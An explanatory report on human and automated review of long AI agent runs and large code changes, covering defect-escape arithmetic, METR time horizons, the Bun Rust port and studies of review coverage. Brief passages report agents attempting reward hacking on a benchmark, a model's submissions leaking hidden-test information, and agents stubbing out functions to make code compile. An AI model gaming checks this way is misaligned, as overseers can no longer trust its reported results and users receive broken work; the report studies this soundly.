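# Human evaluation of long agent runs and large code changes

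## Agent runs, code changes and the checks applied to them

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. Companies now give agents programming jobs that would take a person hours or weeks, and researchers have them run experiments and draft papers. Someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. A person can read all of a short answer, but an agent that runs overnight may produce several thousand lines of code and an even longer record of its work. Hardly anyone reads all of that, so people rely on automatic tests, partial reading and, increasingly, other AI systems that look for problems.

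### From request to acceptance

An agent run produces a trajectory and a work product. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results it received. The work product is what the agent hands over for judgement, such as a code change, a report or a paper. In an ordinary case, a shop's staff can download a list of orders from its website, but the download breaks whenever a customer's name contains a comma. A programmer describes the fault to an agent and asks for a fix. The agent searches the code for the export function, writes a short plan, edits two files and tries the download on a sample order. It still breaks, so the agent reads the error message and edits again. It then runs the project's tests, finds that it has broken something else and repairs that too. The trajectory records all of these steps, and the work product is the resulting code change.

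The code change arrives as a pull request, which is a proposal to alter the main codebase. The main codebase is the shared copy from which the team builds its product. Reviewers see the change as a diff, which shows the lines removed and added. A server runs the tests on the new version. A person reads the diff, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves the change. The team then merges it, or accepts it into the main codebase. If trouble appears later, the team can revert the change (undo the merge), although this gets harder once other work depends on it.

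Tests and code review cover different things. A test runs the program on inputs chosen in advance and compares the output with what the test's writer expected. If nobody thought of a name with a quotation mark in it, no test covers one. A reviewer can reason about untested inputs, but the diff contains only the changed lines, and the fault may lie in how they interact with an untouched file. Neither check covers the run itself. If the agent emptied a table in a shared database while trying things out, the trajectory would show it but the diff would not, and in ordinary practice almost nobody opens the trajectory.

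Tests of this kind are outcome checks, which cover the final result but not how the agent reached it. Most agent benchmarks work the same way. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 large software projects, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of a chat service, and scored only the final state of each agent's machine. The team also audited all 1,300 trajectories separately, with the help of an AI judge, and found that agents had at least tried reward hacking in 13.8% of them. Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the intended task.

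### A simple model of what gets through

In this report, a defect is a fault in a work product that a competent, fully informed reviewer would want fixed. Defects include wrong answers from a program, security holes that no one has used yet, and code so tangled that the next programmer will struggle to change it. The detection rate of a check is the share of the defects present that it finds. An escaped defect is one that every check before acceptance misses.

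Suppose a change contains D defects, tests find a share t of them and review finds a share r. Tests leave D(1 − t) defects for the reviewer, who misses a share 1 − r of those, so

escaped defects = D(1 − t)(1 − r).

With D = 20, t = 0.6 and r = 0.5, tests find 12 defects, the reviewer finds 4 of the remaining 8, and 4 escape. If r falls to 0.2, the expected number of escapes rises to 6.4, though the tests are as good as before. The review rate might fall because the change is too long to read with care; reviewers tend to find a smaller share of the defects in large changes. Longer changes also have a higher D. A change ten times as long, with the same defect density, starts with 200 defects, and at the lower review rate 64 escape, sixteen times the original number.

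The weak point of the formula is that it treats the two checks as independent. It assumes that the reviewer is as likely to find a defect the tests missed as one they caught. Often that will be false, because a subtle defect is subtle for everybody. The same detection rates can produce quite different results depending on how far the two sets of finds overlap:

| With D = 20 and t = 0.6 | Escapes if r = 0.5 | Escapes if r = 0.2 |
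|---|---|---|
| Review finds what the tests missed, as far as it can | 0 | 4 |
| The two checks are independent | 4 | 6.4 |
| Review finds only what the tests also found | 8 | 8 |

In the bottom row, better review does not reduce the number of defects that escape. A milder and more realistic case is a mixture. Suppose half of the 20 defects are easy, with t = 0.9 and r = 0.8, and half are hard, with t = 0.3 and r = 0.2. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, but 5.8 defects escape instead of 4, and nearly all of them are hard. The reviewer's detection rate on the defects that tests miss is therefore what matters, and the reviewer's overall detection rate may overstate it.

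The model is also limited because it gives every defect the same weight and assumes that someone repairs each defect found without adding a new one. D is known only in experiments where somebody planted the defects. In real work, a team learns of an escaped defect only when the defect causes trouble or somebody looks again, so any count of escapes is a minimum.

### How large the work has become

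The best-known measure of how much an agent can do is the time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

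The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to the chart in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chart has since carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. One reason is that the current suite has few long tasks. When METR (2026) released it in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more.

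The human times are uncertain too. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The growth of the horizons is much better established than their level. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

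Even a benchmark with automatic scoring depends on people who read trajectories to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, it found that the result depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated cheating. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs, and several people then examine the flagged ones.

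METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained, well specified and automatically scorable. In November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When models were asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Figures from real work are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take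 four to eight.

SWE-Marathon gives a better idea of how much reading a run creates than the figures above, which don't measure it. Its developers estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, and the agents had 2 to 10 hours. The median run had 2,347 steps. At half a minute per step, a reader would need almost 20 hours to review a run of that length, about twice the longest time limit for any agent. No agent solved even 30% of the tasks, so much of that reading would be of failed work.

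### A million-line change: the Bun port

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, rules out many such mistakes before the program runs. In May 2026 Sumner had agents translate all of Bun, 535,496 lines of Zig excluding comments, into Rust in 11 days. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, so a person reading it in the same 11 days would have had to read more than one line a second without a break.

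In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he checked the rewrite. His account is unusually detailed, but he has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5. He estimates that the rewrite cost about $165,000 at list prices, and thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

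Sumner began by talking with the model for about three hours, which produced a written guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. After a three-file trial, up to 64 copies of the model worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers received the diff without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught real defects, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner had to notice other problems himself. When he asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions and had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comment to justify it.

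The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is in TypeScript and so did not need translating. On one Linux system it had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. Sumner waited until the suite passed on all six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, tried a number of commands by hand and then merged the code. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and he read a lot of the code, but not all of it, with the Zig and Rust side by side. Few projects start with both a working original that defines the right behaviour and a large test suite for comparing the two versions.

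The port soon reached users through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has used it since a release of 17 June. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program.

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. Zig always evaluates the expression inside the assertion, but the Rust counterpart that the agents chose is removed from the version that users receive. The expression also added a file to a list that the development server needed, so without it the server's automatic reloading failed in certain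 projects. The two lines look equivalent to a reviewer, and a test on the developers' debugging build passes because the line still runs there. Review and tests can therefore both miss the same bug, an overlap that the independence assumption leaves out.

Another regression came from a placeholder value. The agents had set the size of a storage block to 64, where the original used 2,048, and left a comment that the value was temporary until a later phase. The smaller size cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. The change had passed every check even though the comment was in the diff.

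The 19 regressions are the defects that got past the tests and the reviewers and were found in the eight weeks after the merge. Nobody knows how many defects the port originally contained, so this count can't be used to calculate a detection rate for either the tests or the reviewers.

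## How code reviewers find defects, and how detection changes with the size of a change

A reviewer first has to work out what the author was trying to do, usually from the description of the change and the request behind it. The reviewer then reads the changed lines with that purpose in mind and follows their effects into code that the diff doesn't show, such as other functions that call the one that changed. Reviewers also compare the new code with the project's conventions, such as those for naming and error reporting. They then approve the change or send it back for revision.

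Some defects are visible in a single line, but others appear only when the reviewer compares two distant lines. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli describe a 31-line change to the text editor jEdit that lets users rearrange the columns in a file browser. The change adds a function that expects a column's old position and then its new one, but the line that calls the function passes the new position first. Each line looks fine by itself. Researchers call this a delocalized defect, because finding it takes knowledge of several parts of the code. The same change has two wrong boundary checks, which a reviewer can spot without looking anywhere else. When the researchers gave 45 developers a memory test, those with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects, but hardly more of the other kinds.

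Reviewers tend to go through files in the order they appear on the screen. Bacchelli (2022) reported that in more than half of reviews the reviewer started with the first file shown, and almost 40% of moves between files were to the next one in the list.

### From formal inspections to lightweight review

Systematic study of code review goes back to Michael Fagan's work at IBM, published in 1976. Fagan tried many arrangements and settled on a procedure for up to 250 lines of text or code at a time, according to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a 2006 book by Jason Cohen, founder of the software company Smart Bear. Participants in a Fagan inspection had a set amount of time to prepare, worked from a checklist and then met in person to discuss the code.

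Inspections were slow and hard to fit into teams that change their code every day. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) also cites several studies which found that inspection meetings did not help people find more defects. Most teams now use a lighter process, in which one or two people read the diff in a browser when they have time and write comments next to the lines. They don't have to use a checklist or set aside a fixed amount of time.

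The lighter process is also easier to skip. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review all their code and found that only two did. In those two, they classified over 1,400 changes that authors made during review. About three-quarters improved maintainability, for example through better names, comments or structure, and a quarter changed what the program does. Earlier studies in companies and universities had found the same ratio. Reviewers therefore do a lot of work that tests can't, but not every review comment identifies a bug.

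### The Cisco study

The well-known advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing product, before it entered the shared codebase. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear ran the study with its own review software, Code Collaborator, and wrote up the results, so it had a commercial interest in showing that lightweight review works.

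The software recorded the lines and person-hours in each review. Reviewers could also log defects in it, but Smart Bear did not fully trust those entries. The company instead picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions, according to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post on the full write-up. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so renaming a variable counted as much as fixing a crash. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but found none in 61% of the sampled reviews.

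The number of defects found per 1,000 lines dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. In its summary for the website CM Crossroads, Smart Bear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. In 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. Smart Bear concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to read the million lines that agents added to Bun.

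### Defects found per line and the share of defects found

The figure that falls in Smart Bear's chart is the defect density. Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* defines this as the number of defects that reviewers find in a given amount of code, "not how many there are". A detection rate needs both numbers. If a change has L lines and d defects per line, and the reviewer finds F defects, then

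defect density = F / L

detection rate = F / (dL) = defect density / d.

A lower density therefore means a lower detection rate only if small and large changes have the same d, and nobody knew d at Cisco. Large changes may contain a lot of moved or repetitive code with few defects. Suppose a change of 2,000 lines has 20 defects and the reviewer finds 12. The detection rate is a respectable 60%, but the density is only 6 defects found per 1,000 lines, which would look like a poor review on Smart Bear's chart.

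The curve also has a simpler explanation. According to Conley, Smart Bear concluded that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate, whatever the size of the review, and told readers to expect about 15 an hour. If the rate is constant and reviewers don't spend proportionally longer on large changes, they will find fewer defects per line as changes grow, even if they read just as well.

For example, suppose 2,000 lines of new code contain 100 defects, which matches Smart Bear's rule of thumb of at least 50 per 1,000 lines. The author can submit the code as ten changes of 200 lines or as a single change. The reviewer spends 24 minutes on each small change, reading 500 lines an hour, and finds 15 defects an hour throughout.

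| How the 2,000 lines arrive | Total reading time | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten changes, 24 minutes each | 4 hours | 60 | 30 | 60% |
| One change, 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 | 3 | 6% |
| One change, time in proportion to size | 4 hours | 60 | 30 | 60% |

Submitting the code as one change cuts the detection rate from 60% to 6% if every review gets 24 minutes, but makes no difference if reading time grows with the size of the change. Smart Bear's chart doesn't show whether the large change overwhelmed reviewers or they ran out of time.

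The example is too simple because few people can read code well for four hours without a break. If the reviewer found nothing after the first 90 minutes, the single large change would yield only 22 or 23 defects. Breaks would help, but not if the reviewer has only 24 minutes in total. The constant rate is also doubtful. Conley bases it on the fact that reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews. That is closer to an upper limit than to a constant, since reviewers found no defects in most of the sampled reviews.

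The reading-speed result has a similar problem, because defects found per line equal defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour will fall below the study's average of 32 per 1,000 lines if they read faster than about 470 lines an hour. This arithmetic would therefore put the threshold very close to Smart Bear's 450. Finding defects could also affect reading speed, since people move quickly through code that looks fine to them and slow down when they have a defect to write up.

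In about 15% of the reviews Smart Bear studied, the author had added notes to guide the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have stopped the reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation because reviewers were disagreeing with the notes and looking elsewhere in the code. Conley thought the second more likely and wanted to know how often reviewers caught defects in the annotated lines, but Smart Bear had not published that figure.

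The Cisco data do not show that reviewers lose the ability to find defects once a change reaches 200 or 400 lines. Keeping changes small may still be good advice, particularly where reviewers have a fixed amount of time.

### Experiments with planted defects

Baum and colleagues had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review three code changes with planted defects: the 31-line jEdit change, a 233-line change with 10 defects, and a 490-line change with 9. To compare sizes fairly, they used one type of defect, a call with its arguments in the wrong order, which appeared in the small change and in one of the larger ones. Reviewers were significantly better at finding it in the small change.

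This is better evidence than the Cisco curve because it measures the share of known defects that people found. However, everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were fresh, and the larger changes were also more complicated. A plausible reason for the result is that larger changes have many more pairs of parts to compare. The small change had 3 separate parts, which make 3 pairs, while the 233-line change had 21 parts, which make 210. Most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones are related.

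However, splitting a change does not necessarily raise the detection rate. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) compared reviews of large and split changes by 28 professionals and graduate students. Splitting led to fewer false reports but made no difference to the number of defects found. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

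Large changes also have more files far down the list, and a file's position can affect whether reviewers find its defects. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants a change of five short files, roughly 250 lines in total, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. One defect denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, contrary to the comment above the code. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK. About half the participants saw the files in the opposite order.

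| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount defect is statistically significant, but the difference for the shipping cost defect could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues describe the first as 64% lower odds, which corresponds to a drop of about two-fifths in the share of people who found the defect. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them thought the position of the discount defect had made no difference to whether they found it.

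Across both orders, the 106 participants found 48% of the defects, and 30 of them found neither of the two. The change was well under Smart Bear's limit of 400 lines, and the results already exclude people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review. The participants didn't know the code or have a stake in it, so a team reviewing its own product might do better. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a careful review of a small change finds nearly every defect. Neither this experiment nor Baum's used a change of more than 490 lines, so they don't give a detection rate for the thousands of lines that an agent can produce.

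Reviewers' attention declines in the same way in real projects. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found fewer comments on later files, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and for test files, which attract fewer comments. The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) estimates the drop in their data at around 16% per file. Rahman, Codabux and Roy's *Does Order Matter?* (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file in a change lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%.

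It is much less clear that the uncommented files contain more missed bugs. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to touch it included a bug fix there, which they recognised by words such as "fix" or "error". By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, against 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and because the method finds missed bugs in more than half of all files, it is probably counting a lot of ordinary later work as bug fixes. The rate also showed no steady trend with the size of the change. It was above 60% for changes of two or three files, 35% for ten files, and above 59% for twenty or more. These figures are too noisy to settle whether reviewers miss more defects in large changes.

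### Useful comments and missed defects

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper on their company's experience, Microsoft researchers Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern maintainability. The share of comments that the change's author considered useful fell as the number of files in the change grew, although the decline became noticeable only at 20 or more files. That share was 33% when the reviewer had never reviewed that part of the code before, and about 67% by the third time.

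The paper's data do not fully support its title. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply from Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. Suppose a change has 20 defects. One reviewer writes 40 comments, 6 of which identify defects. Another writes 4 comments, 3 of which do. The first reviewer's share is 15% and the second's is 75%, but the first has found twice as many defects. The share of useful comments has the same limitation. A team can use it to check whether reviewers are wasting the author's time, but a reviewer who makes one useful comment and misses everything else would score 100%.

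The reply slightly overstates its case when it argues that, if reviews averaged four comments, more than half would include one about a defect. If every review had four comments and each comment had an independent 15% chance of being about a defect, the figure would be 48%, and it would be lower if defect comments cluster in a few bad changes. The main objection still holds, because nobody can work out from Microsoft's percentages how many defects the reviewers missed.

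### Review and defects after release

Another approach is to test whether code that received more review has fewer defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, they measured the share of reviewed changes and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their statistical models accounted for other influences, such as a component's size and its earlier defects.

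Components with more reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the effect was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Discussion seemed to matter more consistently. In all three releases with enough data to test this, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted up to five additional defects in components where authors had approved most of their own changes.

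The evidence from Qt that review coverage affects defects isn't very solid, because the effect appears in a different release depending on the method. In version 5.0.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had defects after release, compared with 23% of the others, and a direct test found no significant difference. In version 5.1.0, the figures were 11% and 35%, a clear difference. Yet the statistical model found that review coverage mattered in 5.0.0 and dropped it as uninformative in 5.1.0.

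Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, confirmed that suspicion. They repeated the analysis on the original Qt data, which McIntosh gave them, and then on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed with the release and with the other variables in the model, and models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects, the size of a component and the number of people who had worked on it were more reliable predictors. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, which may explain why the lack of discussion had appeared to cause later defects. When the team discussed the findings with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures.

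Review may still have an effect. Teams may review their riskiest code most carefully, which would hide some of the benefit. There was also little unreviewed code to compare with, because 90% of the components in Qt 5.0.0 had a review for every change and Chrome requires one.

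## How much human review agent-written code receives in 2026

In the older studies, people wrote the code. Agents have made code much quicker to write, but people don't read it any faster, so a team that accepts the extra code must either spend more time on review overall or spend less time on each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of that choice and covers 28 months at one software company.

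### A company that doubled its output

The company sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. He and colleagues obtained usage logs and records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

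AI's contribution to the increase is less certain. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold, though other methods give smaller effects. They could not make the same comparison for the company's review capacity, which is a single series over time, so those trends do not isolate the cause.

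The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half.

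Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where the extra pull requests went:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Almost nine-tenths of the additional pull requests got either an approval without comment or no human review, and the number with no human review rose ninefold.

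A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems. Most of the sampled reviews at Cisco also found no defects. But the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed flat. If reviewers had read the additional changes as closely as the earlier ones, they would probably have commented on more of them, unless the new code was cleaner or an AI reviewer had already raised the same points.

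The changes were mostly short. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, far below Smart Bear's recommended limit of 200, and the share with 500 lines or more rose from 10% to 14%. The number of changes was a bigger problem for reviewers at this company than the length of each change.

Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Changes received less human review across the company, partly because managers chose, late in the period, to send some through AI review and automatic approval. The company kept up by putting fewer changes through full review, which did not get faster. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at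 least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

### Why merge and revert rates say little about quality

Despite much less human review, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. A team that stopped reviewing could merge everything. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a new fix. An unexploited security hole or a duplicated function will rarely lead to a revert.

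Growth in the number of easy changes can also hide a rising revert rate among the others. Suppose a team merges 100 changes and reverts 2. A year later it merges 310, of which 100 are like the earlier ones and 210 are easy additions. It reverts 4 of the first group and 2 of the second. The overall revert rate has fallen from 2% to 1.9%, although the rate for the original kind of work has doubled to 4%.

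The revert figures make it unlikely that thinner review let through many more changes that broke the product straight away. In the simple model of escaped defects, a fall in the reviewer's detection rate from 0.5 to 0.2 lets 60% more defects through. If the same proportion of them led to reverts as before, reverts per pull request would also rise by 60%. He and colleagues estimate that at this company reverts per developer grew 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. The data cannot show whether AI reviewers caught such changes, agents made fewer of them, or human reviewers had seldom caught them before. The last possibility fits the earlier finding that most changes made during review concern maintainability.

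Less reassuringly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they cannot tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. As a check, they compared what developers did in the week after merging AI-authored changes and other changes. After AI-authored changes, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were busier in general. The check leaves out fixes by other developers and bugs that surfaced more than two weeks after the merge.

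*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) offers a more direct comparison for open-source code. It examined 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people, all from popular Python projects, for commits that had introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But project teams mainly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may have favored the agents in the comparison. The data also end in November 2025, so they do not cover the larger jobs that agents have taken on since.

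### The open-source record

Open-source projects offer far more cases than one company because their review histories are public. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61%. AI systems alone reviewed 7,625 of the other 12,975, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. Recorded reviews by people appear on 5,350 pull requests, or 16% of the full sample. The paper's text gives the share reviewed by both as 40.34% of reviewed pull requests, but its table gives 31.1%, which matches 4,034 out of 12,975.

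People may have read some of the other 84%, because Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if a maintainer read it and approved it silently. By that rule, the human review rate at He and colleagues' company in 2026 would be about 21% instead of 68%, which is much closer to Duma and colleagues' 16%.

The 61% also depends heavily on the choice of projects. For a fairer comparison, Duma and colleagues looked at repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people:

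| In the same repositories | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |

In these projects, people were about as likely to comment on an agent's work as on a person's. In the remaining repositories, 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. Much of the low overall figure therefore reflects projects where agents' changes get few review comments. The data do not show whether those projects treat human contributors differently.

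The content of human comments did differ. About 26% of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully, but may equally have seen only that a check failed. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues class as human review include "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The comparison between agents' and human pull requests also does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

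Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared merged pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from the nine months to June 2026. The pull requests came from 2,135 repositories that develop AI software. The researchers detected AI involvement in about 17% of those submitted in the final quarter of the later period. This is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace.

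In June 2026, people reviewed 79% of merged pull requests without detected AI use and 71% of those with it. These percentages count every pull request equally, so the busiest repositories have the most influence. When Bodkin and colleagues instead averaged the rates of individual repositories, weighted by their number of regular contributors, both figures came to 78%, which means a typical contributor works in a project that reviews both kinds at the same rate. The gap therefore comes from repositories that merge many AI pull requests relative to their number of contributors and review a smaller share of them.

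People reviewed a much smaller share of changes from accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues analysed separately. That share fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the study, it was 44% in June 2026, so much of the decline came from projects that joined the sample later. The researchers chose these accounts by volume and did not establish how much of the accounts' work AI had written.

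Human review comments became sparser whether or not pull requests showed signs of AI. In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per 1,000 changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 where there was no sign of AI (46% of the early 2024 rate) and 1.44 where there was (36%). The weighting that closes the gap in review coverage does not affect these figures.

A fall in comments per line has the same weakness as the defect density in the Cisco study, because it can come from longer changes as well as from less commenting. Bodkin and colleagues publish enough data to separate the two:

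| Average per reviewed pull request | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments on the code | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, and the rest of the decline comes from longer pull requests. In June 2026, reviewers wrote as much about a change with detected AI use as about any other, but spread their comments over more code. The line counts include generated files that people don't normally read, so they may overstate how much more code reviewers had to cover. Still, if defects grew with the number of lines, reviewers would have needed to comment more on each change to keep up.

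### What reviewers and laboratory staff report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports how developers judge their own reviews, which comment counts cannot show. It draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 35% said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least half the time. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often.

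The survey had a 9% response rate, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, more respondents reported a decrease than an increase in pull request descriptions that lacked context. Respondents reported no overall change in how often changes lacked evidence of testing, and 71% said they now concentrate more on matters such as design and intent. Those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up, although Newman and colleagues think that people under more pressure may be more likely to use it.

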